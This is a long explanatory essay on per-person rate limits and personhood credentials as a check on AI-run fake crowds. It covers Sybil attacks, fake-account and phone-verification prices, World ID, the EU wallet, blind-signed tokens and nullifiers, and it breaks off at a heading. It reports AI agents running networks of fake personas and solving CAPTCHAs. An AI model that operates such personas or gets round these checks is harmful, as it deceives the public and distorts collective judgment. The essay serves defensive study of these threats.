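# Per-person rate limits as a check on AI-amplified influence

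## What a per-person limit is and what it is meant to stop

A per-person rate limit, or cap, is a ceiling on how many actions one verified human may take in a set period, however many accounts or programs that person uses. A forum might allow each person ten posts a day, and a public consultation might allow each resident one submission. Such limits are older than AI (one person, one vote is an example), but AI has given them a new use. One operator with a language model can now write in the voices of a thousand different people, which once took a staff, so anyone who reads comments, petitions or polls to learn what people think can mistake one operator's output for the views of many people.

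Labour costs used to limit this sort of fakery. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that deceptive campaigns relied on human workers, which limited both their scale and their quality. But automation could already overwhelm an institution that invited comments from everyone. In 2017, while the US Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to repeal net neutrality rules, bots sent it nearly 18 million comments using far cruder methods than AI now offers.

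### Synthetic consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, uses the term "synthetic consensus" for the illusion of majority agreement that a fake crowd can produce. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* describes the illusion as "everyone is saying this". To create it, an operator can run many AI personas, each with its own memory, tone and posting rhythm. The personas join separate communities and spread the same narrative in each, worded the way that community talks. They like the posts that carry it, so the narrative looks popular. Real readers then shift towards what seems to be the general view, because people tend to follow the norms of their peers more than the evidence.

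An operator who posts through a thousand personas can do harm even if every post is true, because this makes one opinion count a thousand times. The pooled judgment of a crowd can beat that of experts, but only if its members judge independently.

For contrast, Schroeder and colleagues point to the Russian Internet Research Agency's human-run campaign on Twitter in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI removes. Reports differ on how far AI has already done so. In September 2026 The New York Times reported, in a story reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), that hundreds of AI agents had opened networks of fake accounts by themselves and filled them with political posts. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian ones, though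 the Times's sources called the campaigns crude. In its threat report for the second half of the year, Meta (2026) identified generative AI in every covert network it described, and said that detection by behaviour still works. A month after the Times story, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale, and expected mixed teams of people and AI to come first. The difference matters less for a per-person limit than it may seem, because a fake crowd needs accounts whether agents or employees run them.

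DiResta (2026) stresses in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether such crowds change many minds is a separate and open question. A cap could therefore succeed completely at shrinking a campaign that was not persuading anybody.

The *Science* article puts detection first among its remedies. It recommends that platforms scan live traffic, under public audit, for coordination too unlikely to be chance, and test their detectors against simulated swarms. (Schroeder (2026), in *IO Factory*, has since built such a simulator and run it with up to 100,000 agents.) The article also calls for optional labels on suspect posts, an international observatory that publishes verified incidents, and measures to stop platforms and sellers from profiting from fake engagement. It calls proof of humanity "no panacea" because millions of people online lack identification, biometrics carry privacy risks,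 attackers can hijack verified accounts, and real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Yet it ranks stronger proof of where content comes from among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, and it suggests letting people post anonymously once they have been verified. It sets no numerical cap on what a verified person may then do, which a per-person limit would add.

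### What the limit attaches to

Rate limits on the internet usually apply to something other than a person, most often an account. Companies that sell access to AI models, for instance, set quotas per organisation, per user or per access key, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A limit on each account doesn't stop someone from using more accounts. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that one Tel Aviv company in the Times investigation said it had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to AI agents. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and the company describes the project as defensive research with little success. Still, under a limit of ten posts a day per account, 1,000 working accounts could publish 10,000 posts a day.

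Other services count devices, phone numbers or network addresses. These are harder to multiply than email accounts, but Adler and colleagues judge that none is scarce enough to show that two holders are different people, since anyone can get virtual phone numbers in bulk. Network-address limits can also be too strict, because everyone in a library or a student residence may share one allowance.

A limit per payment ties each allowance to a fee or a credit card. Unlike an account limit, it makes a large fake crowd more expensive than a small one. But the fee weighs most on people with little money, and a well-funded or profitable campaign can pay it. If the service only checks that a card exists and charges nothing, people can use virtual cards to get around the check.

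A per-person limit sets an allowance for each human being. It requires a personhood credential, which is digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person and need not reveal who they are. An issuer, such as a government office or a private organisation, verifies the person and gives them the credential. The service then sets a quota (the number of actions allowed) and an epoch (the period after which the quota renews). *Clear Human Web* (2026) sets out a design in which each person gets at most a fixed number of identities per website in each epoch, and any program acting for that person has to share them.

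The capped action can be one of several things, and the choice affects what the cap protects:

- Votes are the simplest case. The quota is often one, and the count itself decides the outcome.
- A quota on accounts limits how many separate people someone can appear to be. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site might allow each person up to three verified accounts, unlinked to one another. This limits the volume of posts only if each account has a posting limit as well.
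- A quota on posts, which can extend to comments and forwarded messages, limits how much one person can say.
- A quota on API calls, the requests that one program sends to another, limits how much text someone can get from a hosted AI model. It has no hold on an operator who runs a downloaded model on private hardware.

### The basic bound

Suppose that one party controls C credentials and that the quota is Q actions per epoch. The service refuses any action beyond the Qth on the same credential, so within one epoch

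total actions ≤ C × Q

This expression does not include the number of programs the party runs or the quality of its AI model. The cap is appealing because it makes output grow only with the number of credentials, rather than with computing power, which is cheap and getting cheaper.

In a forum with 1,000 verified members and a quota of five posts a day each, an operator with one credential can publish only five posts a day, even with a hundred AI programs. If the operator gets control of 20 credentials, the limit rises to 100 posts. If the other 980 members post once every two days on average, they write 490 posts a day. The operator then holds 2% of the credentials but writes 100 of the 590 daily posts, or about 17%. People rarely use their full quota, while software can use all of it every day, so a generous quota favours whoever automates. Cutting the quota to one post a day would reduce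 the operator to 20 posts, but it would also keep the most talkative real members from posting for most of the day.

The limit also applies to each credential, so a person who holds several can exceed it without cheating. Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist side by side, each giving a person at most one credential, because a sole issuer would have too much power over who may take part online. If a forum accepted credentials from three issuers, each person would still be limited, but to fifteen posts a day instead of the stated five.

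An operator who wants more influence than C × Q actions would give can respond in four ways.

The operator can obtain fake credentials by deceiving or corrupting an issuer, so that C grows with no additional people behind it. The operator can also rent real credentials from people who passed the check themselves, in which case C grows even though the issuer has made no mistake. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design puts a price on renting but does not prevent it.

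The operator can also try to get more influence from each action without changing C or Q, with a more persuasive message, a better-placed audience or an account that many people already follow. The bound does not limit this, because a post counts as one action whether ten people or ten million read it.

Finally, the operator can act where no cap applies. According to Meta, Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, spreads its material across as many platforms as it can, using advertisements and a constantly renewed stock of imitation websites. A posting quota on one network would not affect most of that activity. It would have even less effect on the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, because nobody needs a verified account to put up a website. Schroeder and colleagues describe how that network copies articles across hundreds of web domains with few human visitors, apparently so that AI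 companies' crawlers will collect them as training data.

### Why someone has to vouch for people

The bound depends on C being hard to increase. One party can try to increase it dishonestly by controlling many identities and posing as many participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that a large network cannot in practice rule out such attacks by itself.

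Douceur considered a network of computers that get information about one another only through messages. A participant can check whether a new identity is distinct from the others in three ways: ask a trusted authority, test the newcomer directly, or rely on identities it has already accepted. Douceur examined the last two methods in a network with no trusted authority.

Direct testing means setting a task that one machine could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But machines differ in power, so an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 50 identities, even if everyone takes the test simultaneously. If they take it one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to create any number of identities.

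Vouching does not stop an attacker from creating fake identities. Suppose a newcomer needs five accepted identities to vouch for it. An attacker who already holds five can admit as many fakes as it likes. Even an attacker with a single minimal machine can gain identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 participants, it can present a different identity to each group of five and collect 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 identities, each vouched for by five participants.

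Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority, except under conditions that no large system could meet. All participants would need nearly equal resources, the whole system would have to test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants.

A per-person limit enforced by a test of human effort, such as the distorted-letter puzzles known as CAPTCHAs, relies on a resource test in Douceur's sense, with human attention as the resource. An AI system that solves the puzzles gives its operator an enormous supply of that resource, so the test no longer separates one person from a thousand. A limit by device or address does have an authority behind it, but not one that set out to count people. Network addresses depend on the bodies that allocate them, and Douceur warned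 that an apparently unrelated change to such a scheme can undermine the systems built on it. His example was a proposed privacy extension to internet addressing.

The theorem shows that a network needs an authority, but not whether any actual authority is good enough at telling people apart.

### The case for personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a system to supply the authority, with two requirements. First, each issuer gives at most one credential to a person, and uses expiry dates or repeated checks to limit theft and transfer. Second, the holder uses a separate pseudonym with each service, so that neither the services nor the issuer can trace what the person does, even if they pool their records. A service can still count how often someone has used a credential for a given purpose.

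In August 2024, their confidence rested on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. An issuer can use the first inability by requiring people to appear in person, or to show a document such as a passport that they once had to appear in person to get. The cryptographic assumption applies to particular algorithms at a particular date, so designers have to update it as codebreaking improves.

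The paper therefore argues that personhood credentials counter the scale of AI deception "by enabling per-credential rate limits on activities", a claim that the rest of the evidence has to test. Fake personas would become scarce because each needs a credential. Banned users could not return endlessly under new names, because an attacker whose credential is suspended would have to find another.

The paper grants that someone may hand a verified account to an AI agent or post misleading AI text from it. It argues that one account will struggle to spread such material without other, seemingly independent accounts to amplify it. This seems right for synthetic consensus, which by definition needs many accounts, but the argument is weaker for an account that already has a large audience.

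A per-person limit also assumes that the amplifying accounts are hard to get. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of what Sybil attacks cost, treats personhood checks as a way of controlling who gets in, which by itself does little to raise the cost of concentrating influence afterwards. Its guarantees for per-user quotas hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their personhood credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

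## How a service checks that each credential belongs to a different person

To stop anyone from collecting several credentials, an issuer has to establish that each applicant is a real person and that they have not enrolled before. The second takes more work, because the issuer must compare the applicant with everyone it has already accepted, using something each person has only one of. Many common checks skip this comparison or base it on something people can easily get more of, such as a phone number.

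### Puzzles

A CAPTCHA asks a visitor to solve a puzzle, such as picking the squares of a picture that contain a bus. It records nothing that would identify a returning visitor, so it cannot catch duplicates. Paying people to solve the puzzles has also long been cheap. By 2010, according to *Clear Human Web*, a market resold human solutions for as little as one dollar per thousand.

Software has since taken over much of the work of solving CAPTCHAs. One program passes every challenge in a widely used version of reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. AI agents still fail some tests that require a realistic series of actions. But solvers catch up with each new defence within months, while the puzzles have become harder for people.

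Some large platforms still rely on CAPTCHAs. In late 2025 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, tested the sign-up checks of seven social networks and bought fake accounts and engagement on them. PPC Land reports that Instagram and X let the researchers create accounts after solving a CAPTCHA, and that Bluesky had no barrier. A standard fake Instagram account cost 0.008 euros. The price was about ten times higher on Facebook, which blocked the accounts the researchers tried to create themselves.

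### Phone numbers

A platform that checks phone numbers texts a code to the number an applicant gives, and the applicant enters the code. The platform can refuse a number that already has an account. But one person can hold many numbers, and some companies run SIM farms, banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive codes for anyone who pays.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge have published these companies' prices daily since July 2024 in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which then covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and territories. The index's *Methodology* explains that the team found seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and took prices from a few of the ten busiest. The averages give more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock.

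*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) analysed the data from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. The average prices below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, and the last column multiplies them by a thousand.

| Country of the phone number | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
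| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Elsewhere, a SIM card can pay for itself quickly because it can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover its cost on the popular apps and then profit from the others.

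Prices also differ by platform, with a verification costing an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but $0.10 for X or Instagram. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, told The Jerusalem Post that verifications for messaging apps may cost more because those apps vet users more strictly. WhatsApp said it also screens accounts using technical and behavioural signals.

The listed price can understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms block because their data often identifies them as business numbers. At the average American price of 26 cents, a 21% success rate means a working account costs about $1.24 if the buyer also pays for the failures, which is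 still little for an identity that is supposed to represent a person.

The team also found that verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but found no link between elections and prices on networks such as Facebook and Instagram. The researchers think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a foreign number would expose an account posing as a local. An influence operation therefore has to buy numbers in the country it is targeting, which raises demand there. Most Facebook users, by contrast, would not notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia. This explanation fits the pattern, but the index records prices and stock, not buyers, so the researchers are inferring who caused the rise. The 15% rise adds only about 15 cents to the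 average price of a WhatsApp verification.

### Rules on SIM cards

The Cambridge team argues that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation by making fake accounts more expensive. The average price of a fake account is 49 times higher in Japan than in Britain, but the comparison does not separate the effect of identification rules from the effect of more expensive SIM cards.

The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, bans SIM farms. The Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business* describes two new offences, possessing and supplying a SIM farm, with exceptions for anyone who has a good reason or has made adequate checks. The maximum penalty in England and Wales is an unlimited fine. The government planned for the ban to start six months after the Act became law, at the end of October, so any effect on prices would only now be starting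 to appear.

The Stack reported doubts about how much a ban would achieve against scams, since many of the calls are thought to come from abroad. Fake accounts present the same difficulty, because an operator who loses British numbers can register on Facebook with numbers from another country. The ban should therefore matter most for WhatsApp and Telegram, where the number's country is visible. Similarly, after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

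Some countries limit how many SIM cards one person may register. India's general limit is nine. Such a rule turns the phone check into a loose per-person limit. If a platform allows one account per number, one person can honestly open at most nine accounts, and an operator who wants 1,000 needs SIM cards registered to at least 112 people, or false registrations. But the platform gets this protection only if it refuses numbers from countries without a limit.

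### Payments

For a payment check, the service requires a card, a fee or both. It can refuse a card it has seen before, but banks do not try to limit each customer to one card, so different cards may belong to the same person. If the fee is five dollars an account, a well-funded operator can pay $5,000 for a thousand fake accounts more easily than some honest members can pay for one.

Some buyers already pay far more than the usual price of a fake account. In the NATO experiment, YouTube accounts ready to place advertisements cost 12.93 euros each, while standard ones cost 0.067 euros. A fee of a few euros would deter someone who wants cheap likes sooner than someone who wants to advertise.

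### Government documents and the EU wallet

Services that check documents online usually ask for a photograph of an identity card or passport and a matching selfie. They can catch duplicates by comparing document numbers, which states try to limit to one per person. The photographs are the weak point because the service sees only images, which AI can generate. Adler and colleagues therefore want institutions to reconsider their confidence in selfie-based checks used on their own.

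A stricter sign-up check does not necessarily make manipulation expensive. VKontakte, a Russian social network, had the strongest barriers in the NATO experiment. It required registration through a mobile app and government-curated identity verification. Four weeks after the purchase, it had removed 96% of the fake accounts the researchers had identified, the highest share among the seven platforms. But a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers cost 3.52 euros there, against about 12 euros on X or YouTube. VKontakte had removed only 30% of the fake engagement, so buyers could keep much of what they had paid for after the accounts were gone.

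The European Union's Digital Identity Wallet uses data signed by a state instead of a photograph. It is a phone app that holds a resident's official set of personal identification data, and EU rules require each set to be unique within the country that issues it. A service can ask for proof that someone holds such data without asking for a name. An operator who wanted a false set would have to deceive or corrupt a state authority, or acquire a second official identity. So few wallets are in use that false sets have no established market price.

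But the wallet doesn't yet support a per-person limit. To enforce one, a service must recognise someone who returns, and the wallet can give it a pseudonym to do this. But under the current specifications, a person may hold several pseudonyms with the same service, and may delete one and get another. Someone who had used up a quota of five posts could post five more under a new pseudonym. The European Commission has discussed a pseudonym that would limit how many identities a person can have in one place, and mentioned troll farms as a reason. According to *Clear Human Web*, the wallet's technical framework still requires this, but the present design does not support it.

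The rollout is also late. Every member state was supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December, a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still working on certification requirements, and the launch is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026) reports that Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners.

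Public services that require electronic identification must accept the wallet from the end of 2026. Certain private providers, in fields such as banking, telecommunications and transport, must do so a year later, according to the Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. The authority, which runs Estonia's state information systems, is still building the register that services must join before they may request wallet data in Estonia. A small forum that wanted to cap its members' posts would also have to register or use a registered intermediary.

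Digital rights groups object that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). The regulation requires that operators be unable to observe how people use their wallets, but this depends on detailed rules that few people read. The campaign group epicenter.works found that one draft would have stored every user's transaction logs on a server where the wallet operator could see them. The Commission withdrew that wording in November 2024, and the logs stay on the user's device, according to the group's *eIDAS quick analysis* (2024).

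### Iris scans

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues a credential called World ID. An applicant goes to an Orb, a football-sized device that photographs their face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and checks whether any earlier applicant had the same one. If none did, the applicant receives a World ID to keep on a phone. According to an account on longform.social, the Orb deletes the original images by default, and the system splits the codes into fragments on separate servers.

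Of the checks in use, World ID's iris scan compares people most directly. A person can buy more SIM cards but can't get a second set of irises, so an operator who wants 1,000 World IDs needs 1,000 people. The obvious way to recruit them is to pay them.

The scan also does not establish who uses the credential later. World's product for the video service Zoom addresses this by matching the image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the call. The resulting badge stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). More frequent checks would make a credential harder to hand over but would interrupt honest users more often.

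About 13 million people had verified themselves with World by June 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and nearly 18 million, or about one person in 450 worldwide, had done so by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In April, World (2026) named Docusign, Okta, Tinder, Vercel and Zoom as companies bringing World ID to their users. The Zoom product became generally available to business customers on 18 October. World lists financial firms such as Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among its first partners but has named no bank as a customer. But the company behind World laid off staff in June, and Biometric Update reports that the project has struggled to show that it can earn revenue.

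Regulators in several countries have objected, mostly to how World collects data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, and the Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025. The court and the commission both considered people's consent invalid because World gave them cryptocurrency for enrolling. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project.

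World replies that it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the holder's phone. Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable" (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*).

This addresses the fear of a central database of iris images better than it addresses the general objection. To recognise a second attempt, the system has to keep something derived from every iris it has accepted, even if no single server can read it. If World erased every trace of a person's code, that person could enrol again, so a duplicate check is hard to reconcile with a complete right to deletion, however the data is encrypted. A failure would also have longer-lasting consequences than a leaked phone number, because nobody can replace an iris. The orders from Kenya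 and the Philippines, however, concern the payments, and an issuer could scan irises without paying anyone.

### Vouching and live tests

A vouching system requires endorsements from existing members instead of documents or biometrics. Counting endorsements does not work because, as Douceur explained, fakes can endorse one another. Later designs such as SybilGuard use the shape of the network instead. An operator can create any number of links among its own fakes, but each link to an honest member requires winning that member's trust. The fakes therefore tend to form a large cluster with few links to everyone else, and the system limits how many identities it accepts across those links.

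If a service judges credentials by their holders' social connections, anyone creating a fake has to befriend real people. AI makes this easier if the friendship can happen online, since one program can hold thousands of conversations. Requiring people to meet in person would make it harder again. The service may also mistake honest newcomers with few contacts for fakes, because they resemble the edge of a fake cluster.

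The SybilGuard paper acknowledges that an authority could easily control Sybil attacks by requiring a government-issued number for each credential. But it argues that everyone in the world is unlikely to trust a single authority, and that requiring sensitive information would probably scare users away.

Live tests require all participants to solve problems at the same moment, so that nobody can take the test twice. A project called Idena identified people this way. The test takes an honest person a little time at a fixed hour, but an operator who wants many identities needs a different human being for each one, provided that AI cannot solve the problems. However, people can give their results to someone else after the test, and Idena participants rented theirs to puppeteers, operators who controlled the accounts of many real people.

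### People without credentials

Each of these checks excludes some people. The EU wallet requires a smartphone and an official identity. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but its strongest credential, "Proof of Human", requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

One reply is that nobody has to use these systems. The wallet is voluntary and generally free, and Estonians, for example, can keep using their identity cards. Adler and colleagues add that some issuers could rely on government documents and others on biometrics or social ties, so someone who cannot use one may be able to use another.

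That helps only if each service accepts more than one kind of credential or admits people who have none, and a cap makes the second option difficult. If a forum lets unverified visitors post without limit, an operator will post as one. If it turns them away, it excludes people without credentials along with the bots. The forum could label unverified posts or publish them more slowly, which would reduce both problems but solve neither.

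### The power to revoke

A state that issues identities can also revoke them, which stops people from speaking wherever a credential is compulsory. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design leaves this power in place. In that design, a person uses the wallet once per epoch to collect anonymous tokens. If the state revokes the person's identification data, the tokens already collected remain valid until the epoch ends, but the person can't get more. If an epoch lasts a month, a dissident could keep using tokens for at most a month after revocation. A longer epoch would give more protection, but would also let thieves use stolen credentials for longer. A state that runs the token issuer, or obtains its records, can also learn who collects tokens and how often, though not which sites they visit.

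Adler and colleagues answer such worries partly by comparing personhood credentials with what institutions might otherwise adopt. Without a private way to tell people from programs, institutions may turn to identity systems that link a person's legal name to everything they do online. When the paper appeared in 2024, Chinese authorities had just proposed a national system to tie online activity to legal identity. The comparison is a fair argument for choosing personhood credentials over that kind of system, but a weaker one for requiring them on a forum that currently has no identity check. Issuers outside government would help more, because a person whose state had revoked one credential could still use another.

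### One person with several credentials

Accepting credentials from several issuers answers some of the objections about exclusion and state power, but it weakens the per-person cap because each issuer can check for duplicates only among its own applicants. Even the EU wallets have this gap, since their identifying data is unique only within a country and a citizen of two countries might hold two sets. *Clear Human Web* points out that when issuers set different quotas, one person's limit is the sum of those quotas.

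Because one person may hold credentials from several issuers, a forum could lower the quota on each credential. Suppose it accepts three issuers and wants nobody to post more than six times a day. With a quota of two posts per credential, a person with all three can post six times, but a person with only one can post twice. The people with one credential are likely to include many of those whom the additional issuers were meant to bring in. The issuers could instead compare their lists and remove duplicates, but they would need a common marker for each person, which makes people easier to trace.

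The sum also assumes that every issuer is honest. If one signs credentials without checking anybody, its contribution to the total has no upper limit, however careful the other issuers are. The forum can stop accepting that issuer's credentials, but the fake identities can keep posting until it notices the problem.

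## How actions are counted without identifying the person

A forum that allows each person five posts a day has to detect a sixth. The simplest method is to require a credential with every post and count the posts under the credential's serial number. But this also gives the forum a list of everything that person has posted. Other sites that ask for the credential see the same serial number, so the sites can combine their lists into one history, which the issuer can link to the person's name.

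A wallet could instead hold many copies of the credential, each with a different serial number, and show each copy only once. This would stop sites from matching their records, but as Lorenzo Porcelli notes in *Clear Human Web*, an issuer that cooperates with them could still recognise every copy. The forum would also be unable to count each person's actions, because the sixth copy would look like a new person.

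Two cryptographic methods can count actions without this tracking. The issuer can give each person a fixed number of anonymous tokens, or the site can ask for a code that is the same each time the same person repeats an action.

### Blind-signed tokens

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a token without seeing it. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in the early 1980s for electronic payments. The RSA version works with remainders. In a small example, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. If we keep only the remainder after division by 33, raising a number to the 7th power undoes raising it to the 3rd.

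1. The person's browser picks a random token, 4, and a random blinding number, 8. It calculates 4 × 8³ = 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 2, and sends the 2 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs it by calculating 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 29, and sends back the 29.
3. The browser removes the blinding by finding the number that leaves 29 when multiplied by 8. That number is 16, the signature on the token.
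4. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers, because 16³ = 4,096 leaves 4, the original token.

The issuer has seen only 2 and 29. Another token with a different blinding number could have produced the same 2, so the issuer can't recognise the 4 when someone spends it. Real keys have hundreds of digits, which stops anyone from working out the secret number. Real systems also sign a scrambled form of the token, so nobody can invent a signature and then calculate a token to match.

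Porcelli's design combines such tokens with the EU wallet. Once per epoch, a person's browser requests a refill of tokens from an issuer. The wallet gives the issuer a pseudonym made for that issuer and proves that the person holds official identification data. The issuer checks that the data is valid and records only the pseudonym and how many refills it has had. It then signs k tokens blind, and the browser stores them.

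When a person opens a participating site, the site lists the issuers it trusts and the browser sends one token. The site checks the token's signature without contacting the issuer, and opens a session if the signature is valid and the site has not received that token before. The token reveals only which issuer vouched for the visitor.

Timing can still reveal who someone is. If a person collects tokens at 10:00 and visits a site at 10:01, the issuer and the site can compare records and guess that the same person did both. The browser therefore collects tokens in advance. An issuer could also mark a person by signing their tokens with a key used only for them, so the browser accepts only the key that a public list gives for everyone. The visitor's network address remains visible unless they use an anonymity network such as Tor.

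A bigger weakness for a per-person limit is that the issuer cannot see where people spend their tokens, so it cannot set a quota for each site. Each person's tokens must cover every site they visit in an epoch, and Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what people need for reading. If ordinary browsing takes 50 tokens a day, an operator can spend all 50 on one forum. Porcelli designed the system for reading and says that comments and votes would need a pseudonym for each site.

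### Nullifiers

A nullifier provides such a pseudonym. The browser calculates it from a secret in the person's credential, the name of the site and the current epoch:

nullifier = F(secret, site, epoch)

F always gives the same output for the same inputs, but it is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the output to the secret. The browser sends the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the nullifier comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. The site then checks its list for the epoch. If the nullifier is there, this person has already acted, and the site refuses the action. If not, the site accepts the action and adds the nullifier to the list.

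Each person has a different code on each site and gets a new one each epoch. Nobody comparing lists of codes can tell which ones belong to the same person, and each site can delete its list when the epoch ends.

This enforces a quota of one, which suits a poll. To allow five posts a day, a designer can add a counter to the formula and require proof that the counter lies between 1 and 5. Each of the five posts then has a different code, so readers can't tell that one person wrote them all. A sixth post would have to reuse a number, which would repeat a code. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential with this effect for use on the internet. The holder can present it a fixed number of times, and nobody can link one presentation to another.

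Some schemes also expose people who break the limit. In k-times anonymous authentication, which dates from 2004, a user remains anonymous for k uses, but anyone can identify a user who exceeds that number. Rate-limiting nullifiers, which developers in the Ethereum blockchain community proposed later, encode the sender's secret key as the value of a straight line at x = 0. The line's slope changes every epoch, and each message reveals one point on the line. Many lines pass through a single point, so the key stays hidden until a second point determines the line. If someone sends two messages in an epoch that allows one, revealing the points (2, 13) and (5, 22), anyone can calculate that the slope is 3 and the secret key is 7. The other members can then remove that key from the group.

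### The bound on identities

Let N(p, s, e) be the number of separate visitors that person p can appear to be on site s during epoch e. If issuer i gives each pseudonym kᵢ tokens per epoch, then in Porcelli's design

N(p, s, e) ≤ Σ kᵢ, summed over the issuers that the site accepts.

The bound holds because each session uses up a token that the site has not seen before, the site takes tokens only from issuers it accepts, and each of those issuers signs a limited number. The bound also requires every accepted issuer to verify people and count honestly, and each person to have only one pseudonym at each issuer.

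The table gives the largest number of visitors that one person can be when every issuer has the same k.

| Issuers the site accepts | Pseudonyms per person at each issuer | k = 5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Three | 10 | 150 | 30 |
| Three, one of them dishonest | 1 | No limit | No limit |

Even with k = 1, a person counts as one visitor only if the site accepts a single issuer. The bound also applies only to the number of sessions, so it doesn't limit what people do in them. If each session lasts an hour and the site allows ten page requests a minute, 15 sessions allow 9,000 requests. A forum would therefore need to limit posts within a session or require a token for each post.

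Today's EU wallets do not meet the second condition, since they let people replace their pseudonyms. The specifications don't tie a pseudonym to the identification data that the wallet shows with it, so the issuer can't reliably tell when two pseudonyms belong to one person. If the issuer counted by the identification data instead, it would be recognising people by their official identity, which the design tries to avoid, and the count would fail once wallets began showing each copy of the data only once. A phone can also hold more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.

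Porcelli's preferred version would have no issuer. The wallet would derive a nullifier directly from the state's identification data, and N would be at most 1. The EU's specifications for zero-knowledge proofs do not yet cover pseudonyms, and the reference wallet app does not enable the proofs.

### Choosing the epoch and the quota

Two quotas with the same average can allow very different campaigns. Under a quota of five posts a day, an operator who controls 20 credentials can publish 100 posts on any one day. Under a quota of 35 posts a week, the same operator can publish all 700 in an hour, perhaps the hour after a televised debate. A daily quota has a smaller version of this problem, because the operator can post 100 times just before midnight and 100 times just after. For a poll, the epoch should last as long as the poll, or everyone gets another vote when the quota renews.

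Short epochs reduce privacy somewhat when a system uses blind-signed tokens. An issuer and a site that want to find out who spent a token only have to consider the people who collected tokens in that epoch. That group might contain 10,000 people with a monthly epoch but only 500 with a daily one. But a short epoch limits the damage when an issuer signs tokens without checking anyone, because those tokens expire sooner.

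### Punishing abuse without knowing who did it

In Porcelli's token design, a site can end an abusive session but can't recognise the visitor who comes back with another token. The issuer could refuse to give that visitor more tokens, but it never learns of the abuse. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft protocol for programs that visit websites, has the same gap. A site can limit each program's requests, but the protocol doesn't support blocklists or audits of a program's behaviour.

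Nullifiers let a site ban people. If the code changes every epoch, the site can refuse a person until the epoch ends. If the designer leaves the epoch out of the formula, the ban can be permanent, but the site can then link everything the person has ever done there. Adler and colleagues accept this by giving each person a lasting pseudonym at each service. People would lose little privacy this way on a forum where they already post under a username, but they would lose more on a news site, which could record every article they read.

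### PACT and MoLE

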